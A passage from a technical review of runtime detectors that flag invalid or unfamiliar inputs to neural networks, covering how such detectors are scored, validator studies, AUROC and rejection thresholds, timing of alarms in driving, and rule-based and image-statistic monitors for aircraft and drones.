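Guérin and colleagues argue that detectors exist to stop wrong answers and that researchers should judge them by how well they do so. Judging them by how well they find unfamiliar inputs is a substitute, based on the belief that a network has learned what its training data contained. Researchers do not need this substitute to evaluate a detector, because they have labelled test images and can see which ones the network gets wrong.

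To find out how good the substitute could be, they simulated a perfect OOD detector. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets had new content, three had changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three came from attacks. Using two networks for each collection gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images came from which set, so they could reject every OOD image, accept every other image, and count how many of the network's errors this caught.

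The perfect detector did best on new content, but even there it caught fewer than 93% of the errors in the median scenario. It missed the errors that the network made on familiar images. It caught a smaller share when the OOD images had a changed appearance or came from attacks, and also discarded many correct answers.

These shares depend heavily on how common OOD images are. Suppose a network mislabels 6% of familiar images and receives 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 with new content. It makes 600 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so the perfect detector catches 94% of all errors. If only 100 images have new content, the network makes 700 errors in total and the detector catches 14% of them. A system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs therefore gains little from a detector that detects only those inputs.

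Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking changed when they counted errors caught instead of OOD images caught. The choice of target affects how engineers build a detector too. Most detectors learn what is normal from all the training images, including those that the network itself gets wrong. When the researchers left those images out, one simple detector caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no increase in unnecessary alarms.

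The opposing view is precautionary and treats unfamiliar inputs as invalid even if the network handles them correctly. A network that has never seen fog may read a foggy sign correctly, but nobody has grounds to expect this, and it may misread the next one. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) note that high accuracy on the training distribution does not guarantee high accuracy outside it. Dario and colleagues similarly disregard correct answers outside the ODD, because the network should not receive such inputs.

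Engineers can write rules about operating conditions, such as "no more than 3 nautical miles from the runway", before they train any network, and keep them each time they retrain. Nobody can write equivalent rules for the model scope. Dario and colleagues also point out that monitors based on rules about operating conditions can be verified and certified.

The main drawback of precaution is that the system rejects inputs the network would have handled correctly. In the runway experiment, a detector that compared images with the training data rejected about 95% of those with the heaviest artificial fog. The network handled 71% of the foggy images correctly, not far below the 80% it managed on the originals. Dario and colleagues consider so many rejections acceptable because such conditions are rare, but they would be harder to accept at an airport that has fog most winter mornings.

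Not every correct answer on an unfamiliar input is luck. A network that gets 71% of more than 2,000 foggy images right has learned something that carries over to fog. But engineers had no basis for relying on it before that measurement, so precaution is reasonable until someone has tested the network in fog. If the error rate is then acceptable on enough labelled images, engineers can extend the ODD to include fog, and a detector that still rejects foggy images would discard good answers for no benefit.

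Li and colleagues add that people often want a network to cope with a change rather than report it. A hospital that buys a new scanner, for example, wants its diagnostic network to keep working. Improving detection can interfere with this. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about images from outside its classes, it became better at detecting most kinds of new content, but its accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%.

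Guérin and colleagues have the better argument about how to judge a detector, since an error does the same harm whether or not the input was familiar. But their argument does not determine what a detector should examine. They describe the two targets as ways of evaluating detectors rather than different kinds of detector. A rule about distance or a comparison with the training images may still catch many errors. According to Valentin and colleagues, European aviation guidance calls for monitoring the network's input, output and internal representation of the situation.

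In practice, an invalid input is best understood as one that the network should not be relied on to handle, either because its output is wrong or because nobody has evidence that its output is likely to be right.

### When automatic checks and people disagree

Semantic validity became important in software testing because generators such as DeepXplore can alter an image until it is unrecognisable, and an error on such an image is of little use to an engineer. Dola and colleagues checked the output of three generators with a network that had learned what the training images look like. On average, it classed 42% of the generated tests as invalid. The check counted tests as valid if they resembled the training data, and the researchers did not compare its results with human judgement.

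Riccio and Tonella had people and automatic validators judge the same generated images. Five generators each produced 100 images for a handwritten-digit task and 100 for a task using photographs of house numbers. Four of them also produced 20 images each for ImageNet. The generators started from a 5 in the digit tasks and a pizza in ImageNet, and the network under test misclassified every image they produced. Two people from a pool of 220, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, looked at each image and either chose a label or marked it as not belonging to the task. The researchers kept an image only if both people agreed about its validity. The automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, each use a network trained on the original data to reconstruct an image, and reject the image if the reconstruction is poor.

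The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, but much less often on some images. Among digits altered by the generator DeepXplore, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 that people considered valid and accepted all 18 that people considered invalid. The original digits have a completely black background, so faint grey noise that hardly affects human readers makes an image very different from the training data.

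The validators had the opposite problem on ImageNet, where they accepted every image, including six that people had rejected. They agreed with people 87% of the time only because people had accepted 87% of the images. Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet is so varied that the validators learn to reconstruct almost any picture from familiar small details, even if the picture as a whole makes no sense.

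The two human assessors agreed on at least 93% of the handwritten digits from each generator, but on only 68% to 76% of the house numbers and half of one generator's ImageNet pictures. Discarding the disputed images makes the remaining labels more reliable, but also removes the borderline cases, which are probably the hardest for a validator.

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared four validators on handwritten digits and driving scenes. They took 100 original images from each collection and altered them in five ways with three generators. Four volunteers judged whether the altered images were valid, and a third person decided whenever two disagreed. Each validator's average agreement with the volunteers was between 49% and 77%, depending on the task. Validators that measure how far an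 image's network-computed features are from those of valid images did best, with 72% agreement on digits and 77% on driving scenes. But even these validators failed badly on some images. One generator blurred the driving scenes so heavily that the volunteers rejected all 100, yet three of the four validators accepted at least 99 of them.

The volunteers chose a label for each digit, but for driving scenes they judged whether the image was likely to occur in real driving, for instance whether the road was clear enough to steer by. The driving question is close to a test of realism, which Riccio and Tonella separate from validity. The researchers needed a different question for driving because a steering network has no list of labels, but the results for the two tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

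These validators measure something other than what people mean by validity, so one remedy is to train a validator on human judgements. In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) took the images and labels that Riccio and Tonella had collected, enlarged the ImageNet part to 480 images, and had 96 more people judge them. They used 70% of the images to adapt a network that already recognised everyday objects, and tested the resulting validator, DeepNaqqal, on the rest. They compared it with six other validators, including three general-purpose AI models that were given a written definition of validity with each image. In a second test, they trained DeepNaqqal without one generator's images and tested it only on those images, repeating this for each generator. The table shows how often the validators agreed with people.

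| Task | DeepNaqqal | Best other validator | GPT-5.1 | DeepNaqqal, unseen generator | Best other validator, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 83.4% | 78.2% | 96.0% | 83.0% |
| House numbers | 85.9% | 79.2% | 75.2% | 81.9% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet | 96.1% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 93.9% |

DeepNaqqal agreed with people most often on all three tasks when its training included images from every generator. On unseen generators, its lead on house numbers shrank to about two points, and on ImageNet it fell slightly behind the best alternative. It also needed little data, losing only about one to three points of accuracy when trained on a tenth of the images. Human labels are useful for filtering tests, especially when engineers know which generators they will use. A live camera is a harder case, since its unusual images do not come from any of these generators.

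All three studies with human judges used only artificial images designed to make a network fail, so their percentages do not show how often a validator would be right about inputs to a system in operation.

Testers want to find valid images that the network gets wrong, whereas a runtime detector has to stop them. People judged all the handwritten digits from the generator DLFuzz to be valid, excluding the few on which they disagreed, and still saw a 5 in 99% of them. The network had therefore misread nearly all of these images, and a perfect validity check would have let them all through.

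A correct answer can also be counted as an error when a valid image no longer matches its original label. On average, only 38% of the house-number images that people judged valid still showed the original 5. The generators had turned the rest into other digits, so some of the network's apparent errors may have been correct answers.

### Models that accept almost anything

A clothing classifier has a clear task, so it makes sense to ask whether an image falls outside it. Chatbots and vision-language models (which answer written questions about pictures) have no such limits, because their makers intend them to handle almost any topic.

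*OODBench* (Lin, Bai et al., 2026) calls the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data "ill-defined" for vision-language models. OOD inputs are traditionally drawn from categories absent from a network's training data. But vision-language models have no fixed list of categories, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most leading models.

Lin and colleagues instead look for objects that training probably covered thinly, because they are incidental to the scene or appear in an unusual form. They classify each picture together with the object a question asks about, so the same street photograph could be in-distribution for a question about the bus in the foreground and OOD for a question about a half-hidden bench. They used two older models that score how well a picture matches a description, and classed a pair as hard if both models flagged it. They then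 asked ten vision-language models whether each picture contained the object. Most were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard pairs than on ordinary ones. GPT-4o, the best closed model in the test, was 26% less accurate.

Newer models may lose less accuracy than this. The way Lin and colleagues chose the pairs also made some loss likely, since an object that two models struggle to match with its name will often be hard for a third. For closed models, the evidence that the pairs are OOD is the drop in performance. But if "OOD" just means that a model performs worse, it cannot explain the drop. Guérin and colleagues considered a similar definition for image classifiers, under which a set of images is OOD if accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. They pointed out that this definition describes a whole set, while a runtime detector has to classify individual inputs.

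*FilterRAG* (2025) describes the detection problem for vision-language models as deciding whether the image, the text or their combination is OOD. For example, a photograph of a kitchen and a request to read an X-ray are each ordinary, but they make no sense together.

Larger models and more training data do not remove the need for a boundary between valid and invalid inputs. Li and colleagues used the internal features of a large network, trained on internet-scale data, to separate ImageNet's thousand classes from other objects. They gave a simple classifier labelled examples of both groups, which a real detector would not have. Given one picture from each group, the classifier still misidentified which was the outside object more than 5% of the time. With so much training data, the network had probably seen many of the outside objects. They counted as outside only because they did not belong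 to the thousand classes the researchers had chosen.

Users of a general-purpose model can describe such a boundary in words. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) examines detectors that compare an image with written descriptions of what belongs to the task and what does not. A clothing shop could put "shirt" and "coat" on one list and "handwritten digit" on the other, without training a new network. Maryam and colleagues similarly gave GPT-5.1 a definition of a valid image for each task. Such a description works much like an ODD, and its author can easily leave something out.

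The ODD is therefore the easiest of the four definitions to apply to a general-purpose model, if the organisation using it states a purpose. A bank can decide that its chatbot will not answer medical questions. Semantic invalidity still makes sense, since some questions have no answer, such as what colour the car is in a photograph without a car. OOD is the least useful, because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data, and the boundary would be unclear even if they could.

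The model scope is still the most relevant to safety, but it requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a short factual question, researchers can list the acceptable answers and check whether the model gives one of them. An essay or a long plan has too many acceptable versions to list, so somebody has to judge each answer after the model produces it.

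## What counts as a correct detection

An alarm can be correct under one definition of invalidity and false under another. In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, one detector rejected an image whenever the aircraft's position or angles were outside the ODD. It rejected about 205 of every 1,000 ordinary test images. All of these alarms were correct if an invalid input is one outside the ODD. But the network located the runway correctly in 159 of the 205 images, so 78% of the alarms were false if an invalid input is one on which the network makes an error.

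### Scoring by errors and scoring by familiarity

Researchers who score a detector by errors compare each alarm with what the network did:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | Error caught (true positive, TP) | Miss (false negative, FN) |
| Network right | False alarm (false positive, FP) | Answer used (true negative, TN) |

To fill in this table, engineers need the correct label and the network's answer for every test image. The result describes one network and one detector together. If they retrain the network, some images move to a different row, and the detector's score changes even though the detector is the same.

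Researchers who score by distribution compare each alarm with where the image came from:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Correct alarm (TP) | Miss (FN) |
| Familiar input | False alarm (FP) | Correct acceptance (TN) |

This table doesn't involve the network's answers. Researchers only need two collections of images, one familiar and one unfamiliar, so the test is easy to run. But they have to decide which collection each image belongs to, and they disagree about familiar objects with a changed appearance. *COOkeD* (2025) treats such images as familiar because a classifier ought to be able to label them. The "full-spectrum" benchmark used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does the same, so a detector has to accept altered pictures of known objects while rejecting new objects. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature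 Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead argues that detectors should flag a changed appearance because it can make the network unreliable.

The next table shows how an alarm on each of five images would count for a traffic-sign classifier trained in clear weather.

| Image that sets off the alarm | By errors | By distribution, if fog counts as unfamiliar | By distribution, if only new content does |
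|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign, read correctly | False | False | False |
| Clear sign, misread | Correct | False | False |
| Foggy sign, read correctly | False | Correct | False |
| Foggy sign, misread | Correct | Correct | False |
| Commercial logo | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The three methods give the same result only for the logo and for the clear sign that the network classifies correctly. If only new content counts as unfamiliar, an alarm on a foggy sign that the network misclassifies is a false alarm, even though it would have prevented an error.

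### Unfamiliar inputs that the network gets right

The foggy sign that the network reads correctly is the hardest case to score. Wu and colleagues built Deep Validation to detect inputs that a network will get wrong, so by that standard an alarm on this sign is false. But their paper's title refers to "corner cases", which include tilted, dark and foggy images whether or not the network fails on them. A tester who counted every corner case as a target would score the same alarm as correct.

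A detector's results can depend heavily on whether its target is altered images or errors. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 images and the network misreads 600 of them. A detector flags 580 of those 600, along with 320 of the 400 that the network read correctly. If the target is altered images, the detector has caught 900 of the 1,000, or 90%, and none of these flags is a false alarm. If the target is errors, it has caught 97% of them but has also rejected 80% of the network's correct answers on these images. A test on corner cases should therefore report results separately for those that cause errors and those that do not.

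The argument for calling these alarms false is that each one discards a correct answer. Scoring by distribution also hides this loss as networks improve. If engineers retrain a network until it performs well in fog, a detector that rejects every foggy image discards more correct answers than before, but its score stays the same.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that flagging an input can be correct even when the set of possible labels has not changed. Some changes in appearance make it impossible to label the input properly, and the system should then discard the network's answer. Training the network on every possible change is often not feasible. In medical imaging, for instance, privacy rules and the difficulty of acquiring images make it impractical to collect examples of every artefact that a scanner can produce. Valentin and colleagues would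 also discard an answer, however confident, when the network had not picked up the features it normally relies on.

The runway network's results in fog showed that correct answers on unfamiliar images need not be luck. It is therefore more accurate to count an alarm on a correct answer as false. Whether the system was right to take the precaution is a separate question, which depends on how likely an error was and how much harm it would have done.

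### The measures and a worked example

Suppose a network receives 10,000 inputs and gets 100 wrong. A detector catches 90 of these errors and also raises an alarm on 5% of the other 9,900 inputs. This gives 90 correct alarms, 495 false alarms, 10 misses and 9,405 correct answers that the system uses. The table applies the common measures to these counts, where n is the total number of inputs.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
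|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 15.4% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.26 |
| Safety gain | TP / n | 0.9% |
| Residual hazard | FN / n | 0.1% |
| Availability cost | FP / n | 4.95% |
| Coverage | (TN + FN) / n | 94.15% |
| Selective risk | FN / (TN + FN) | 0.11% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the F1 score combines it with recall in a single number. Coverage is the share of inputs whose answers the system uses, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) introduced safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. The table gives these three measures in the simple form that Dario and colleagues use for separate images.

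In this example, only about 15% of the alarms are correct, so someone who has to respond to them would find the detector unreliable. Someone who relies on the answers that the system uses would still find it very useful, because errors among those answers fall from 1% to about 0.11%. Plain accuracy, the share of inputs on which the detector gives the right verdict, is misleading here because this detector scores about 95%, while one that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

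A detector can have a safety gain above zero and still be no better than random alarms. Guerin and colleagues tested two simple detectors on CIFAR-10 photographs, some of them with altered lighting. One, which used the classifier's own internal features, had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. Dividing the safety gain by the share of wrong answers, and the availability cost by the share of correct answers, shows that the detector flagged about 23% of each. Raising alarms at random on 23% of the photographs would have worked equally well.

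The runway results also look different when converted to selective risk. With all three of their detectors running, Dario and colleagues caught nearly half of the network's errors, but they also discarded about 39% of its correct answers. These rejections together left 59% of all images in use. The network was wrong on 17.7% of those, only slightly better than its 20.2% error rate without a detector.

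A detector can reduce residual hazard to zero without being useful. When Dario and colleagues added the lightest of their three levels of noise to the runway images, their distribution-based detector caught every error by rejecting 99.8% of the images, even though the network had been correct on 68% of them.

### What AUROC leaves out

Every rate in the table depends on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarises the detector in one number that needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half:

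AUROC = P(s(x_wrong) > s(x_right)) + ½ P(s(x_wrong) = s(x_right))

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When researchers score by distribution, they replace "wrong" and "right" with "unfamiliar" and "familiar".

The true positive rate is the share of errors that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. Neither rate depends on how common errors are, so the AUROC doesn't either, but the usefulness of the alarms does. The table shows this for the detector from the worked example, which catches 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct answers, with only the network's error rate varying.

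| Network is wrong on | Alarms that are correct | Alarms per error caught | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 94.7% | 1.1 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 1.5 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 6.5 | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 57 | 0.011% |
| 0.01% | 0.18% | 557 | 0.0011% |

The detector has the same AUROC in every row. The top row represents a test set with equal numbers of good and bad inputs, while ordinary use of a well-trained network is closer to the bottom rows.

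The same effect appears in driving tests. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) tested the detector SelfOracle on three steering networks in a simulator. One version of SelfOracle had an AUROC of 0.951 on the network Chauffeur and 0.902 on the network DAVE-2. At the same setting, it also caught a larger share of failures on Chauffeur than on DAVE-2 and raised false alarms less often. Yet only 20% of its alarms on Chauffeur were correct, compared with 33% on DAVE-2, because failures followed only about 3% of the scored stretches of driving for Chauffeur, but 8% for DAVE-2. A detector's alarms can therefore be less likely to be correct when the network it monitors fails less often.

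Unlike AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall for every threshold, depends on how common errors are. SelfOracle scored higher on DAVE-2 (0.354) than on Chauffeur (0.242), although its AUROC was higher on Chauffeur. Random alarms would score about the share of failures, which was 0.08 for DAVE-2 and 0.03 for Chauffeur, so the scores can only be interpreted alongside that share.

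Many papers on unfamiliar inputs also report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate. The "positive" result is often an accepted familiar image rather than an alarm. FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. The choice of unfamiliar images affects both FPR95 and the AUROC. As *COOkeD* notes, "far" test images differ from the training data in appearance as well as content, which makes them easier to detect than "near" ones.

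### When rejecting an input is worth the cost

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a recognition system should refuse to answer. Suppose that a wrong answer costs c_e, a rejection costs c_r, and a correct answer costs nothing. Let e(x) be the probability that the network's answer to input x is wrong. Using the answer then costs e(x) × c_e on average, while rejecting it costs c_r for certain. Rejecting is cheaper when e(x) × c_e > c_r, or

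e(x) > c_r / c_e

If an error is 100 times as bad as a rejection, the system should reject every input with more than a 1% chance of error. If the classifier's confidence p is the true probability that it is right, e(x) is 1 − p, so the system should reject when p < 1 − c_r/c_e. The rule also leaves the fewest errors for any given number of rejections, because it rejects the inputs that the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

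The same reasoning applies to whether a detector is worth using at all. The detector in the worked example raises 6.5 alarms for every error it catches, so it reduces total harm if an error is more than 6.5 times as harmful as a rejection. If the network is wrong on only one in 10,000 inputs, an error has to be about 557 times as harmful.

A detector can pass this test and still have a poor threshold. The best threshold is the score at which the probability of error is c_r/c_e. The next table shows where this threshold falls if the scores of wrong and right answers follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one possible threshold gives the example's rates of 90% and 5%. The AUROC is about 0.98 throughout the table.

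| Network is wrong on | An error costs as much as | Errors caught at the best threshold | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 100 rejections | 93% | 7.2% |
| 1 input in 100 | 10 rejections | 74% | 1.1% |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 100 rejections | 45% | 0.12% |

When errors are rare, even this good detector is best set to miss more than half of them, because catching the rest would mean discarding too many correct answers. If that leaves too much risk, engineers need a better detector, a more reliable network or a less disruptive fallback.

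Chow's rule is hard to apply mainly because nobody knows e(x). A network's confidence is a poor substitute on unfamiliar inputs, where it can be high for no good reason. Engineers can instead group labelled test images by detector score and measure how often the network is wrong in each group. This takes many images because, by the 3/n rule, showing that a group's error rate is below 1% requires about 300 images without an error.

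The rule also helps with the foggy sign that the network reads correctly. In one of the brightness tests by Guérin and colleagues, a network labelled 55% of strongly brightened photographs correctly. If an error does as much harm as 100 rejections and the system cannot tell the correct labels from the wrong ones, it should reject all of these photographs. More than half of the alarms will be false, but rejecting is still the right decision given the information available. Evaluators can therefore allow for caution by counting such alarms as false and weighting them by the harm they do, which is often small, instead of counting them as correct detections. Disagreement remains only where nobody has measured the error rate, since engineers then have to assume a value for e(x).

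### Setting a threshold from a target false alarm rate

Accepting 95% of familiar images, as Che and colleagues did, is one case of a general method that needs no examples of errors. Engineers compute the detector's score for a set of ordinary images that it did not learn from. If F(s) is the share of these images with a score of at most s, and ε is the false alarm rate they will accept, the threshold is

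θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

With 10,000 images and a target of 1%, the threshold goes just below the hundredth-highest score. If the target is one in 10,000, the threshold depends on a single image, which may be an outlier.

Stocco and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to SelfOracle's scores in normal driving so that the threshold doesn't depend on a few extreme images. In one of their examples, the fitted distribution has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, so the average score is about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a target false-alarm rate of 5% and about 0.065 for a target of 1%. The method works only if real scores follow the distribution at its upper end, where there are few images to check it against.

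In conditions like those in training, the version of SelfOracle that caught the most failures raised false alarms on 4.6% of the scored stretches of driving when the target rate was 5%, and on 0.2% when it was 1%. Each stretch lasted about three seconds, so these rates amount to at most about 55 and two false alarms an hour. The rates rose to 11.9% and 5.2% when the simulator added darkness, rain, snow or fog, so a threshold set on ordinary data controls false alarms only while conditions stay ordinary.

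The 5% target also doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. With that target, the version just described caught 77% of failures, while another raised no false alarms in normal driving but caught only 10%. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.924 and 0.915.

Researchers who have labelled errors can choose a threshold in other ways. When Guérin and colleagues compared detectors of unfamiliar inputs, they used the threshold that gave each detector its best F1 score. This shows each detector's best performance, but engineers could not find these thresholds without a realistic supply of labelled errors.

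### Errors that matter and alarms that do harm

Counting images treats every error as equally serious. In a car, misreading a 30 limit as 20 is much less dangerous than misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit. The general definitions by Guerin and colleagues allow for this by scoring what happens after the network answers. For each input, let S be the total safety score of the events that follow and M the progress that the system makes with its task. Then, averaging over all inputs:

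- Safety gain = S with the detector − S without it
- Residual hazard = S with a perfect network − S with the actual network and detector
- Availability cost = M without the detector − M with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network on its own. The simple counts are a special case in which S is 0 for an undetected error and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same measures to a driving detector and treats unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability.

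Guerin and colleagues used a simulated car to show how much the choice of score matters. The car had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked vehicles. They ran the scene 53 times, adding faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels to the camera images. The detector checked the contrast of each image and looked for objects that appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. An alarm stopped the car at once and ended the run.

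The detector did well when scored frame by frame. It caught about three-quarters of the frames with errors, and false alarms affected only 6.5% of all frames. Its results were much worse when measured by accidents. The car hit the pedestrian in 15% of runs without the detector, and the detector prevented only half of these collisions. It also reduced the car's driving time by 80%, despite the low rate of false alarms per frame, because a single false alarm could end a run of 220 frames. A car that could slow down and then carry on would lose less, so the driving time lost to a false alarm depends on the fallback as well as the detector.

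False alarms can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a detector on a drone that has lost its position and must choose somewhere to land. If the detector rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, possibly above a road. The detector removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers judged each candidate separately, but only about a third when they judged where the drone would land. On some images, it made the landing less safe by rejecting a good site. Coverage and selective risk do not capture this harm, because they measure only how many answers the system uses and how often those are wrong.

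Measuring safety this way requires knowing what would have happened without the alarm. If a car on a real road stops after an alarm, there is no record of whether it would otherwise have crashed. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes studies that run the same simulated scene with and without the detector, then count the dangerous events it prevented and the times it intervened needlessly.

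### Alarms that come in time

In a moving system, an alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. A detector that detects fog one frame before the car leaves the road has classified the image correctly, but too late to prevent the accident.

Timing is especially important for steering networks because a single image has no clear correct steering angle. A car may need one angle for a sharp bend at 60 mph and half that angle at 30 mph, and a small mistake may do no harm if the network's next few outputs correct it. Stocco and colleagues therefore score whole stretches of driving, and the detector's task is to predict failures, defined as collisions or departures from the road. They recorded 72 simulated drives, using three networks on three tracks in eight conditions, and ran the detectors on the recordings afterwards, so the alarms could not prevent any failures.

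They worked backwards from each failure. The 50 frames just before it, a little over four seconds, are the reaction period, which a real system would need in order to respond. The 30 frames before that, about three seconds, form the anomalous window, in which the detector has to raise its alarm. If the failure happens at frame T, an alarm at frame t therefore counts as correct when

51 ≤ T − t ≤ 80

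If the detector raises no alarm in that window, the failure counts as a miss, even if an alarm comes during the reaction period. At the simulator's top speed of 30 mph, the reaction period gives the car roughly 60 metres to respond. Stocco and colleagues exclude the 60 frames after a failure, while the car is getting back on the road. They divide the remaining driving into normal windows of 30 frames, in which any alarm counts as false. They ignore further false alarms that directly follow the first, because the fallback would already be running.

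An alarm can also come too early to count. If rain gets steadily heavier and the detector reacts twenty seconds before the crash, the alarm counts as false because it falls in a normal window, even though it might have helped a driver. Stocco and colleagues expected more false alarms in bad weather because a track can look very different from the training images without causing a failure. The dispute about correctly read foggy signs therefore also applies to stretches of driving.

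SelfOracle's performance declined only slightly when Stocco and colleagues required earlier alarms, lengthening the reaction period to about six seconds. They warn that this may be partly because the simulator made the weather and darkness worse gradually, which gave the detector plenty of warning. It would get almost no warning of a sudden hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars.

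Reducing false alarms can delay correct ones. SelfOracle averages its score over several recent frames so that one odd image does not set off an alarm. If the score jumps suddenly, an average over k frames takes k frames to reflect the full jump. At ten frames a second, averaging over ten frames can delay the alarm by up to a second, which leaves the car less time to respond.

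## Detectors that examine only the input

A detector that examines only the input can finish before the network starts. This gives a moving system more time to react, and the network need not run at all after an alarm. The detector also works with any network, so engineers can change the network without rebuilding the detector. However, it doesn't account for what the network can handle, so it may reject a foggy image that the network would process correctly and accept a clear one that the network would get wrong.

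### Rules on operating conditions

Dario and colleagues describe a normal landing approach for their runway network as limits on six numbers:

| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance from the runway along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Sideways angle from the runway's centreline | up to 4° either side |
| Roll (bank) | up to 10° either side |
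| Pitch | level to 8° nose-down |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | up to 10° either side |

The distance and the two path angles mark out a cone of airspace that narrows towards the runway. Three nautical miles out, the aircraft may be roughly 700 to 1,200 feet up, and one mile out, roughly 230 to 400 feet. A satellite-navigation receiver can supply the position, and motion sensors can supply the roll, pitch and yaw. For each image, a short program compares the six readings with their limits and rejects the image if any reading is outside. An aircraft that is two miles out, on a 3° path and lined up with the runway, but banking at 12°, fails on roll alone, whatever the picture looks like. (The experiment used the position and angles stored with each computer-generated image, so it assumed perfect sensors.)

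Such monitors can be certified because an inspector can read the whole program, test it just inside and just outside every limit, and trace each limit to a written requirement. However, certification does not show that the limits are well chosen.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, set limits for a drone whose neural network detects people on a landing pad. They allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10° of vertical. They limited these quantities because each affects the image. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed can blur the picture, and tilting the camera changes how a person looks from above. The researchers based the values on their training images and engineering judgement. Satellite navigation gives the drone's height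 above a standard model of the Earth's shape, so the program subtracts the height of the ground, taken from a terrain map, to get the height above the ground. An error in the map would therefore cause an error in the check.

Torens and colleagues flew the drone twelve times, mostly over mannequins, and deliberately broke the limits on some flights by climbing to 80 metres, flying at 15 metres a second or tilting the camera by 45°. In a random sample of 587 images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Among the images taken within the limits, it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct. The rules separated good conditions from bad ones for this network, but several flights broke the limits by a wide margin, so the improvement in routine service would probably be smaller.

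Rules can detect only what the sensors measure. When Dario and colleagues added fog and noise to the runway pictures, the position and angles stayed the same, so the rules could not detect the change. For the drone's last flight, Torens and colleagues covered the lens with three layers of clear adhesive tape. The drone stayed within the limits on height, speed and angle, flying at 40 metres and 5 metres a second with its camera pointing straight down, but its pictures were blurred.

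### Simple image statistics

To detect problems like the tape, Torens and colleagues reduce each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey level of the pixels, divided by the maximum of 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, also divided by 255. Haze can lower it.
- Entropy measures how widely the pixels are spread over the 256 grey levels. If p_i is the share of pixels at level i, the entropy is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which the program divides by its maximum of 8. A uniformly grey image scores 0. An image split evenly between two grey levels has H = 1 and scores 0.125. Low contrast gives a low score.
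- Edges is the share of pixels where a filter finds a sharp change from the neighbouring pixels. Blur lowers it.

The researchers compute these numbers for every training image and fit a beta distribution to the values of each number. This distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 whose height is proportional to x^(a−1)(1−x)^(b−1), where a and b set the position and width of its peak. They then choose cutoffs near the ends of each curve, where there are too few training images to justify trusting the network. Dario and colleagues used the same method and rejected an image if any of the four numbers was beyond its cutoff.

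The next table works through a hazy photograph of 1,280 by 960 pixels. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Property | Measurement | Value | Range accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Average grey level 173 of 255 | 0.68 | 0.31 to 0.72 | Pass |
| Saturation | Average saturation 31 of 255 | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.55 | Pass |
| Entropy | 5.6 of 8 | 0.70 | 0.74 to 0.95 | Fail |
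| Edges | 24,576 of 1,228,800 pixels | 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.31 | Fail |

The detector rejects the photograph because two values are out of range, and an engineer can see which two. In the drone test, the tape hardly affected brightness, saturation or entropy. But every image taken through the tape scored 0.01 or lower for edges, and every comparison image scored 0.1 or higher, so any cutoff between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly.

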